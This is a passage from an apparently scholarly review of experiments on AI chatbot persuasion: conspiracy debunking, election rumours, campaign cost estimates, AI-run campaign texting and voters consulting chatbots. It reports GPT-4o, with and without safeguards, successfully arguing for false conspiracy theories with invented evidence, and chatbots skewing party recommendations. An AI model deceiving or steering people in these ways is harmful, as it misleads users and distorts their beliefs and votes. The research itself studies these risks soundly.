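That independent check is valuable because the original team and its collaborators did most of the follow-up work. For example, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) used a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,224 participants. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) applied the method to people who deny election results.

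### Which parts of the conversation matter

The 2024 conversations combined facts, a polite tone, long replies and an apparently neutral machine, any of which could have persuaded people. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 Americans who believed conspiracy theories.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
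|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 points |
| Researchers tell the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Researchers tell the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Researchers warn participants that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 points |
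| Researchers tell the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning made a clear difference. Under this ban, the model's output still described the theory as false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 per cent of these conversations, the model's first message prompted the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. The model made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

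Belief fell at least as much in the version with a more general statement, which left out the participant's evidence. This result also answers an objection to the standard procedure, where the statement often includes that evidence, as in "the moon landing was faked because the flag moved". A participant might lower the rating of that statement after learning why the flag moved and still think the landing was fake.

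The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so tone or length might still contribute. The ban also removed several things at once, including sources, precision and logical argument.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether these dialogues work because people defer to a machine. They presented the AI to some of their 955 participants as a human expert. Belief fell by a comparable amount whether people thought they were talking to an expert or to an AI. Deference to machines therefore cannot be the main cause, although deference to experts of any kind could still play a part.

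In a second *Just the Facts* experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues compared the dialogue with a single message that the model wrote in answer to the participant's stated reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. The single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, with a margin of error from 58 to 101 per cent.

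A general list of facts lowers conspiracy beliefs much less than a dialogue does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. In each, a dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points more than an irrelevant chat did. It also lowered belief more than a static list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points after the attempt on Trump and 6.5 after the killing of Kirk, which implies that the list lowered belief by only about 1 point.

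The tailored message and the fact list were both static, so conversation can't explain the difference between them. More likely, the message answered what the believer had said, while the list left readers to work out what the facts implied for their theory. But the comparison is between separate studies, and little evidence existed so soon after the attacks.

### The same method in the other direction

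If evidence is what persuades people, false evidence might work as well as true evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so belief began at about 55 and could move either way. The model then argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

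| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

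In the first two experiments, the model was about as effective at increasing conspiracy beliefs as at reducing them. OpenAI's standard safeguards did not stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories, though GPT-5.2 later refused almost every such request. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and its arguments as better. This may be because most people have heard the official account of an event but not a detailed case against it.

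Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory by about two thirds but hardly changed the effect of its arguments against one. The truth's advantage therefore depended on this instruction, because participants were not good enough at spotting invented evidence to reject it themselves.

The averages don't show how the size of individual changes differed. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced small shifts. In the fourth experiment, conversations against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote, while conversations in favour had little effect on them.

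For ethical reasons, after the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers added a second conversation in which it admitted the deception and rebutted the false claims. These participants therefore heard both sides. In the first experiment, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points after the first conversation and fell by 19.2 after the second, ending nearly 6 points below where it began.

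If the two effects had simply added together, these participants would have ended 1.5 points above their starting level (13.6 − 12.1). They ended below it instead, probably in part because the correction told them that the first AI had misled them, which an ordinary opponent can't do as credibly. Their net drop was still only about half that of participants who heard only the case against the theory.

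### Paid participants and absent opponents

A critic can accept these results and still doubt that the dialogues would change much outside a study. The objection rests on four claims. Researchers pay the participants, who therefore stay and listen. Nobody in the session defends the conspiracy theory. The AI answers every point the believer makes, which a leaflet or a news report can't do. And believers would never seek out such a conversation. If these claims are true and these conditions matter, the experiments measure the effect of exposure that rarely occurs in ordinary life.

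Payment might distort the answers if participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. The conversations without evidence help test for this. The AI also told those participants that their theory was false, so they could guess the purpose just as easily, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points. If the wish to please explained most of the standard effect, belief should have fallen by similar amounts in both groups. This doesn't fully rule out the problem, because participants may find it easier to oblige when they have a good argument to cite.

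Payment also keeps people in the conversation. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1 per cent of participants assigned to the dialogue left before the final rating, compared with 0.8 per cent of those assigned to the single message. Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as having unchanged beliefs and still found an effect of 12.5 points for the dialogue. But more than 5 per cent of people would surely leave if they were at home and unpaid.

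Participants had already heard the case for the theory, found it convincing and could list the evidence, so it is only partly true that no one defends it. This was pretreatment by the opposing side, and the researchers measured the effect of the AI's case as a counter-message. In that respect the dialogues are closer to ordinary competition than an experiment on an unfamiliar policy, in which people may hear the AI's side first.

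Many participants had already heard arguments against their conspiracy beliefs before talking to the AI. Those who reported more exposure to counterarguments were no harder to persuade, though people who remembered those arguments as weak changed their beliefs less. A general measure of earlier exposure may miss whether people had heard answers to their specific doubts. For example, someone might have been told that the moon landing was real without hearing an answer to their doubts about the flag.

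After the session, participants returned to the friends, websites and podcasts that had surrounded them when they believed the theory more strongly. If those surroundings were enough to restore the belief, the effect should have shrunk by the two-month follow-up, and it apparently did not. This is good evidence that the effect can survive ordinary competition from other sources. However, the people in those surroundings did not know which points the AI had made, so they could not answer them.

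Participants may also have encountered little competing information. Someone who doubts the moon landing can easily go two months without hearing about it, whereas a voter in the month before an election hears from both parties every day. These effects lasted better than those on policy opinions, which could mean that the evidence was more convincing or just that few people were arguing against it.

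A believer whose friends share the theory should face more opposition after the conversation. Costello and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that such people respond less, but they measured belief immediately after the conversation. The dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation among the quarter of participants with the most support from friends and family, compared with about 13 points among all participants. The estimated effect was 6.5 points smaller for a person whose whole circle agreed with the theory than for someone whose circle did not. This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from 19 points smaller to 6 points larger.

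The Trump and Kirk experiments took place while the theories were spreading. Within a week of the attempt on Trump, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged. The dialogues still reduced belief, but only about half as much as they did for older theories. The smaller effect cannot be attributed to competition, because the model also had less evidence to offer. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model more often urged people to wait for the facts.

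One to two months later, the researchers asked these participants about new events. After a second attempt on Trump's life, those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden. The dialogue about Kirk made no detectable difference to suspicions about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower. These follow-ups tested whether the effect spread to other beliefs, not how long the original change lasted.

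None of these experiments included an advocate who heard the AI's case and replied to it. In the experiments where a chatbot promoted conspiracy theories, a targeted correction eliminated its effect within minutes, which suggests that such a reply could matter a great deal. But those corrections were accurate and rebutted an AI that had lied. The researchers did not test whether a skilled conspiracy advocate could similarly undo the effect of an earlier, accurate conversation.

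The claim about answering every point is the weakest part of the objection. A single message that could not answer the believer's reply kept about four fifths of the effect, and replies of half the usual length worked as well as long ones. But the message does need to address the believer's own reasons. An advertisement or a public health leaflet cannot be tailored to these, so its effect would probably be closer to that of the fact list.

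### Election rumours with the rumours present

In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology and elsewhere ran a more contested experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026). They studied prebunking, in which people receive the rebuttal before they see the false claim in full, using a YouGov sample of 5,432 registered voters.

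Each voter was assigned to rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. GPT-4o delivered a rebuttal as an article or through a scripted chatbot, while a control group received material on a different subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims, and rated the rumours from 0 to 10.

Agreement with the rumours was 0.32 points lower in the treatment group than in the control group, equivalent to about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The rumour articles raised agreement by 0.19 in the control group, while agreement fell by 0.13 in the treatment group. Measuring only the change among treated voters would have missed more than half of the effect, because the rebuttal mostly prevented a rise in agreement.

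The rebuttal also lowered voters' agreement with rumours from the topic they had not been assigned, by 0.48 points. Oddly, the effect was larger on these rumours, which the rebuttal had not mentioned, than on the assigned ones. This may be because voters had just read two articles promoting the assigned rumours and none promoting the others. If so, the articles cancelled about a third of the effect. But the margins of error overlap, and the researchers did not randomise whether people read the articles.

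YouGov contacted voters again shortly after the election, and 81 per cent answered. By then, the rebuttal's effect on belief in the assigned rumours was 0.20 points, about 60 per cent of its original size. The rebuttal had initially raised confidence in the national vote by 0.16 points, but this effect had fallen to 0.08 and could have been chance. Trump's victory had shifted Republicans' confidence, relative to Democrats', by about one point, several times as much as the rebuttal had.

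The effects are much smaller than those on conspiracy beliefs, and the rumour articles are only one possible reason. Linegar and colleagues did not restrict the sample to believers, and Democrats started at an average of 2.5 out of 10, which left little room for a decrease. The chatbot followed a script instead of responding to each person's own reasons. The averages also include people who barely took part, and the effects were larger without them.

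The static articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. This fits the result for single messages, but it is weak evidence on its own because only 624 people were in the article version, compared with 4,808 in the chatbot version. The margin of error on the difference between the two versions, calculated roughly from the published standard errors, is about 0.33 points, as large as the whole effect. The chatbot could therefore have been a good deal better or worse than the articles without the study detecting it.

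### Who would start such a conversation

The remaining claim, that believers would not seek out a debunking AI, concerns selective exposure. Participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. The sample therefore included people who would never have chosen a debunking session, so the average effect is a better guide to the dialogue's effect on believers in general. But because participants did not choose the topic, the study does not show how many believers would choose such a session.

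People who would choose a dialogue with an AI probably trust AI more and are readier to revise their views. Both groups responded more strongly in the experiments, but the differences were moderate. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and estimated an effect of 10.7 points even among participants whose trust in AI was well below average. In the first 2024 experiment, the effect was about 12 points among people who scored low on open-minded thinking, though participants answered the questions about open-mindedness only after the conversation. Like the Fox viewers who were paid to watch CNN, reluctant believers seem persuadable once the message reaches them.

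The samples may still lack the most committed believers, since someone who thinks that universities and technology companies are part of the plot is unlikely to join an online research panel. Among participants who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview, the dialogue lowered belief by 9.8 points more than the control conversation did. The effect was 14.7 points among the rest, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

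Even paid panels lose many participants. In the election experiment, the researchers assigned 8,093 voters to a version, but a third were not in the final sample because they dropped out or YouGov removed them for reasons such as rushing.

Evidence from voluntary use is scarce. The original team has put a version of its chatbot online for anyone to try, and links to it from *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello's list of 13 papers. None of the titles mentions a field trial. Ratings from the public chatbot's visitors could show who uses it and for how long, but without a randomised control group they would be a poor measure of its effect, because people who open a debunking tool may already have doubts.

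The result for single messages suggests a way to reach believers without requiring them to opt in to a chatbot conversation. When a believer posts a theory online and gives reasons for it, the post already contains enough information for a model to write a tailored reply, which someone could post underneath. The believer would only have to read it. Other users who believe the theory could also read and answer the reply.

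## How many people a persuasive chatbot reaches outside a study

A chatbot can hold a conversation only with someone who answers, whereas a believer can see a tailored reply under his own post without asking for it. Most researchers who test persuasive chatbots pay people to answer. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) also paid participants in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, but they then tried to recruit people outside the study and calculated the cost of each conversation. Like Zaller, they separated receiving a message from accepting it, and they measured acceptance first.

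### A conversation against a video

In December 2024 the researchers assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot that argued illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who had excelled at school but could not afford college. A control group watched a video on another subject. The preprint reports 5,198 participants. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), which describes the version later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, reports 5,150.

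To give both the chatbot and the video the best chance of working, the researchers based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for human canvassers and chose a video that had worked well in earlier research. On an average of three questions, each with a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects had fallen to 0.21 and 0.20. On the question about college fees alone, both initially raised the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points, which fell to about 5 points after five weeks.

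Some of the chatbots introduced themselves as another human participant and others as an AI, with no detectable difference in how persuasive they were. A campaign that tells voters they are talking to an AI may therefore lose little persuasive effect among those who talk to it. The experiment could not show whether telling people this would discourage them from starting a conversation.

The second experiment had 5,267 participants and covered three policies: college fees, transgender people's use of public toilets, and the minimum wage. It compared the chatbot with a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The two raised the share of supporters by almost the same amount, and on the full five-point scale the advertisements' effect was 0.06 points larger. The chatbots used models from 2024 and early 2025. In later experiments with newer models, Chen and colleagues found that a conversation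 about college fees had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video.

### Three ways to find people to talk to

The researchers then tried to recruit people to chat with the bot, first by buying advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one statement.

In a second round of advertisements, the researchers offered a dollar to anyone who had a conversation. They spent $96.35 on advertising and $168 on gift cards. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 102 wrote at least one statement and 73 wrote at least two. Their third option was Prolific, the website that had supplied participants for their experiments, where a conversation cost about $2.39 including fees.

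If a conversation means at least two statements, about 885 of every 100,000 people who saw the paid offer (0.9 per cent) had one. An effect of 5 points among those people would average 0.04 points across everyone who saw the offer, or about 44 changed minds per 100,000 people.

The 0.9 per cent figure may be too high for a political campaign, because a university ran these advertisements and, as Chen and colleagues note, people respond more readily to surveys run by universities than to those with other sponsors. The conversations were probably weaker too. In the experiments, a typical participant wrote four messages, and a comparison of transcripts showed that people recruited through Prolific engaged more than those recruited through Meta. Someone who types two sentences to collect a dollar receives very little of the treatment that produced the 5-point effect.

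### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues combined the two steps into a price:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ (effect in the survey × share of that effect that survives outside)

The researchers used the 5 points that remained after five weeks as the effect. They based the cost of a video exposure on non-skippable YouTube advertisements, which viewers have to sit through before the video they want. Political practitioners put the price during the 2024 election at about $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each.

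| Method | Cost of one exposure | Effect in the survey | Share assumed to survive | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 offer on Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | 100% | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 5 points | 1% | $100 |

(The exposure costs on Meta include about 5 cents for running the model. Hedrih gives the published range for chatbots as $48 to $75, and the extra dollar may come from rounding.)

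The chatbot's apparent cost advantage in these figures depends on the fourth column. Participants in the experiments had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive if the same video ran as a YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. The researchers used the lowest answer for the video but made no such deduction for the chatbot. They chose the lowest because campaign messages often have minimal effects in the field and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

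With the median answer, a showing of the video has an effect of 0.7 points instead of 0.05, and the cost per persuaded voter falls from $100 to about $7 ($0.05 / 0.007). This makes the video roughly seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. The video needs to keep only a little over 2 per cent of its survey effect to be the cheaper method, so the chatbot is cheaper only if the true figure is near the very bottom of the experts' range.

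The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of advertising. By Google's own figures, a thousand showings cost $2.70 to $8.10, far below the practitioners' $50. At those prices the video would cost about $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, even if only 1 per cent of its effect survived.

The two methods arguably should be treated differently, because the researchers counted a chatbot exposure only when a person had typed something, whereas YouTube counts a showing even if the viewer is looking at a phone or has left the room. Inattention should therefore reduce the video's effect more. But survey effects also shrink outside the study because voters have heard the other side or have firm loyalties, and this applies to chatbot users too. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent of its effect, persuading one voter would cost about $340 to $530.

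The lopsided assumption makes more sense given that the researchers were asking whether chatbots threaten democracy more than existing campaign methods do. By discounting the video so heavily, they made the chatbot look as dangerous as they reasonably could, and they still concluded that it did not pose a substantially greater threat. A more realistic figure would make the chatbot less competitive, so that conclusion would still hold, but the claim that chatbots persuade more cheaply would not.

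Newer models would lower the chatbot's cost, but it would still be several times the video's. If a conversation now has one and a half times the effect of a video, and that effect fades at the same rate, the chatbot's cost falls to about $32 to $49, compared with $7 for the video.

The experiments measured support for a policy, so these prices do not show what it costs to gain a vote. A person who comes to favour lower college fees for immigrants may still vote for the same candidate. Kalla, one of the researchers, had earlier found with Broockman that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. If the same is true of both methods, neither would gain votes on average, however much was spent.

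The methods also differ in how many people they can reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that persuaded 5 per cent of them would gain 5,500 supporters and have no more users to reach. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the Meta offer to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, assuming people kept responding at the same rate. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. Such a campaign would gain 21,000 votes if 1 per cent of the effect remained and 294,000 if 14 per cent did.

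A non-skippable advertisement is about as close as ordinary life comes to forced exposure. Viewers sit through it to see something else. Nobody has to finish a conversation with a chatbot before watching a film, so a campaign that uses a chatbot gives up the advantage of an audience that has to wait.

### Campaigns that text voters

In the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns started conversations another way, by having AI agents text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents that draw on speeches, press releases and policy positions supplied by the campaign. The agent sends each voter an opening text, which the voter can answer or ignore. Some campaigns use the conversation mainly to learn what voters care about, and others try to change voters' minds.

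Ace Parsi, a Democrat standing for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used such an agent. His campaign says it sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 recipients, or 1.7 per cent, had a back-and-forth conversation. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains agents for campaigns, says it sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent. Both sets of figures are self-reported, and the firm has a commercial reason to make its product sound engaging. The firm also counted texts rather than people, so if it texted some voters more than once, more than 1.2 per cent of voters replied.

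Parsi's response rate was a little higher than the 0.9 per cent that Chen and colleagues got by offering a dollar. If each of Parsi's 400 conversations had the lasting 5-point effect found in the experiments, they would change the minds of about 20 people, which is under 0.1 per cent of those texted. At the same rate, Vector's 35,000 conversations would change the minds of 1,750 people across all the campaigns it worked for. Even persuading everyone who replied would change the minds of only 1.7 per cent of the people on Parsi's list.

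Five points is probably too high for a choice between candidates. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on the American presidential election, about 2 per cent of participants changed their stated vote straight after the conversation. At that rate Parsi would gain 8 votes, before any of the effect faded.

The people who reply also differ from paid participants, but it is hard to know whether they are easier or harder to persuade. Some may already support the candidate. Others write to object. Parsi told CBS News that he personally called every voter who had expressed concern about the AI tool itself. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group aligned with the Democrats, argues that chatbots may reach people who would not talk to a canvasser at the door. If she is right, no other method would have reached some of the 400, and those people may have heard less from campaigns and be easier to persuade.

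Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10 to 20 per cent of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. He described one woman who told the agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. An hour of texting may include long gaps between messages, but it is still more engagement than a 30-second advertisement gets. On the firm's figures, about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the texts it sent led to conversations of that length.

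If a campaign randomly chose which voters to text, researchers would need about 5 million people in each group to detect an average effect of 0.09 points across everyone texted. They could instead wait until a voter replied, then randomly assign the agent to make the campaign's case or talk about something neutral. This would limit the comparison to people who answer such texts. To detect a 5-point effect, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to complete a survey afterwards, which is feasible for a firm with 35,000 conversations but not for a campaign with 400. Multiplying the result by the response rate would give the effect on everyone texted.

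Campaigns can also use these conversations to decide whom to contact again. One vendor, Convos.ai, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work for the campaign). Parsi's campaign planned to follow up with human phone callers. An agent that persuaded nobody could still help a campaign direct its volunteers to the right people, a benefit that the estimate of 20 votes leaves out.

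### People who ask a chatbot about an election

Some voters take their questions to a chatbot without a campaign approaching them. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October, about three weeks before the midterms. Eight per cent said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, including 11 per cent of people under 50 and 4 per cent of those 50 and older.

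About three quarters of these users asked where candidates stood on the issues, and 71 per cent checked the accuracy of something they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty per cent looked for suggestions on how to vote. Since these users made up 8 per cent of adults, that is about 3 per cent of all adults.

Other surveys give higher or lower figures, largely because they measure different things. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* gives figures from the polling firm Change Research on what American voters expected to do. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, gives British and Dutch figures for people who want help with their voting decision. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* cites a British figure from the think tank Demos that also includes AI search services.

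| People asked | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, October 2026 | Using a chatbot for election information | 8% | Pew Research Center |
| US registered voters, May 2026 | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | Caucus AI |
| UK voters, before the May 2026 local elections | Had used a chatbot to decide how to vote | Nearly 5% | Erikson |
| UK voters, before the May 2026 local elections | Open to using a chatbot to decide | 14% | Erikson |
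| Dutch citizens, before the October 2025 election | Planned to use a chatbot's voting advice | 10% | Erikson |
| UK adults, 2026 elections | Had used a chatbot or AI search service for election information | 20% | Anchor Change |

The Demos figure is the outlier, but people can now get an AI-written answer without opening a chatbot, because search engines often put one above their results. The three rows about intentions are a poor guide to what people did. In Britain, about three times as many voters were open to a chatbot's advice as had taken it. In the Change Research poll, 68 per cent of voters said they were likely to use news articles, so chatbots have plenty of competition.

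Researchers at Yale studied what people ask chatbots during an election. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that about 2,500 adults from 35 states with Senate races took part in October 2026, using ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Google's Gemini. Thirty-six per cent asked for help in choosing a candidate. This is close to Pew's 40 per cent, but neither figure applies to voters in general. Pew's 40 per cent had gone to a chatbot about the election on their own initiative, while the Yale participants all used chatbots at least once a week and were using them as part of the study.

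Records from Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggest that people rarely bring up elections unprompted. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the company examined 250,000 conversations from October and found that 0.51 per cent, or about 1,275, concerned elections or voting. Most of these users asked about candidates' positions on particular issues rather than whom to vote for. The share of conversations about elections is naturally smaller than the share of people who ask about them. If someone talks to Claude a hundred times in a month and asks about the election once, only 1 per cent of her conversations are about the election, but she counts as a full user in a survey like Pew's.

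### Asking for information and meeting a persuader

People who ask a chatbot for help with voting are in a different position from participants in a persuasion experiment, whose chatbot was instructed to change their minds. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson said the chatbot had turned him away when he brought up politics before. This time, when he mentioned his guiding principles, it replied that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but could help him investigate candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson then described his views, including that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement.

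An assistant can still influence a vote without being told to. In the Yale study, when people asked for a recommendation without giving their own views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14 per cent of such conversations. After people had explained their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent, with Grok and Gemini between them. The researchers did not establish whether the advice was sound or whether anyone followed it.

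A recommendation that only reflects what the user has said may do little more than strengthen an existing leaning. Rafael Batista, who studies AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a voter could come away "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". This resembles the reinforcement that Lazarsfeld and his colleagues found in Erie County.

Recommendations can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Erikson reports that the Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots before the country's 2025 election and found that they vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties. Errors like these could move votes even though nobody intended them to, but the test did not measure how many voters would act on the advice.

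The persuasion experiments are therefore a poor guide to the effect of asking an ordinary assistant about an election. They are a better guide to what could happen if someone changed the assistant's instructions. Suppose every American who asks a chatbot how to vote used one that argued for the same party, with an effect of 5 points. The average effect over all adults would be 0.03 × 5, or about 0.15 points. That is small, but nearly twice the estimate for Parsi's texts, and it would not require contacting voters first.

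### Scarce attention and growing habit

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford University, argues that AI is unlikely to have much influence on elections in the near future. He accepts that AI models can change opinions, but says persuasive messages have to reach people in places where "attention is in short supply". Researchers paid the participants in the experiments to talk to the models, and he thinks it unclear whether other people would engage in the same way.

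The recruitment trials and the texting campaigns support Simon on this point. Between 98% and 99% of people ignored the invitation, whether it offered a dollar or came from a candidate for Congress.

Simon also expects people to find reasons to discount what a chatbot says if they disagree with it, as they do with politicians and newspapers they distrust. The evidence gives this claim less support. In the election experiments, chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters, and people who believed conspiracy theories became less convinced of them even when the theory was important to them. However, those participants had agreed to take part before they knew what the chatbot would argue. Outside a study, people can avoid a source they expect to disagree with, and their resistance would then reduce the number of people the chatbot reaches.

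The main reply to Simon is that reach may grow as people get used to asking an assistant about everything. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in the summer of 2024. About a quarter used them every day. In 2025, Chen and colleagues likewise expected the risk to rise with use, and thought chatbots would become more persuasive as people came to trust them and form attachments to them.

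More chatbot use does not necessarily mean more political use. About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8 per cent of adults, or roughly one user in six, used them for the midterms. If every adult used chatbots and that proportion held, about 16 per cent would consult them about an election and between 6 and 7 per cent would ask how to vote. The average effect in the one-sided assistant example would then double to about 0.3 points. A much larger effect would require people to ask different questions as well as more of them.

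This habit also benefits the companies that make the assistants. A person who opens ChatGPT every morning has no more reason than before to answer a text from a congressional candidate. To use that habit, a campaign would need to reach people through the assistant itself, which it could do by advertising. Erikson notes that OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and that a campaign could pay for sponsored political content in its answers. The owner of a chatbot could also use it to promote a party. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious actors might gain control of assistants that people treat as authorities on elections.

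Regulators can also limit this reach. In March 2026, according to Erikson, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving any voting advice. She considers the ban too broad, because chatbots can help people who find party programmes hard to use. A ban on advice would also leave chatbots able to reach people in other ways, such as by giving them news. In Pew's February survey, 13 per cent of American adults said they got news from chatbots, so more people may encounter politics in a chatbot's answers than ask one about an election.

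## Chatbots that meet opposition and chatbots that meet none

A voter who talks to a chatbot about an election has usually already heard criticism of the side the chatbot supports, and will hear more before polling day. But in the political experiments, participants heard no reply from the other side. A few researchers have since added opposition, mostly by warning people about the chatbot before they talk to it.

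### Warnings about the chatbot

President Trump has often called AI "woke", and some Democrats say it reproduces human prejudices. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether such accusations of bias make a chatbot less persuasive. In a preregistered experiment in December 2025 and January 2026, they studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

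The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI models have biases in no particular political direction and that the companies try to correct them. The other two read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that lean towards the party they opposed. One of these two groups got a stronger warning, which also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician from that party.

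| Before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in the chatbot's effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | |
| Partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35) |
| Stronger partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40) |

About 34 per cent of people who saw the blank screen gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22 per cent of those who read the stronger warning. The chatbot was also significantly less persuasive with either partisan warning than with the general notice about bias.

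The true reduction may be larger than 28 per cent. Every group had a conversation, so the fall of 1.20 includes any change that would have happened without one. If 0.20 of the fall would have happened anyway, the conversation had an effect of 1.00 without the warning and 0.66 with it, a reduction of 34 per cent.

A warning like this is a limited form of opposition because it gives people a reason to distrust the chatbot but no argument for the other side. In the formula for two campaigns, r_A a_A − r_B a_B, the warning lowers a_A and leaves B's effect at zero. It would reduce a 10-point effect to about 7 points, whereas an equally persuasive rival message would cancel the effect.

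In the transcripts, people who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. They had agreed to take part in a study, whereas someone at home who distrusts a chatbot can close it. Warned participants were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A partisan attack could therefore reduce how many people use a chatbot as well as how much it persuades those who do, but the experiment measured only persuasion.

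Warnings about chatbots can reduce political persuasion without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. Also telling some of them which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference. Across two experiments, the warnings reduced opinion change by an estimated 48 per cent.

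That figure is less certain than its margin of error (37 to 60 per cent) suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced opinion change by about 2 points, and the average change without a warning was about 8. That reduction is closer to a quarter, although the two averages may weight the experiments differently. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

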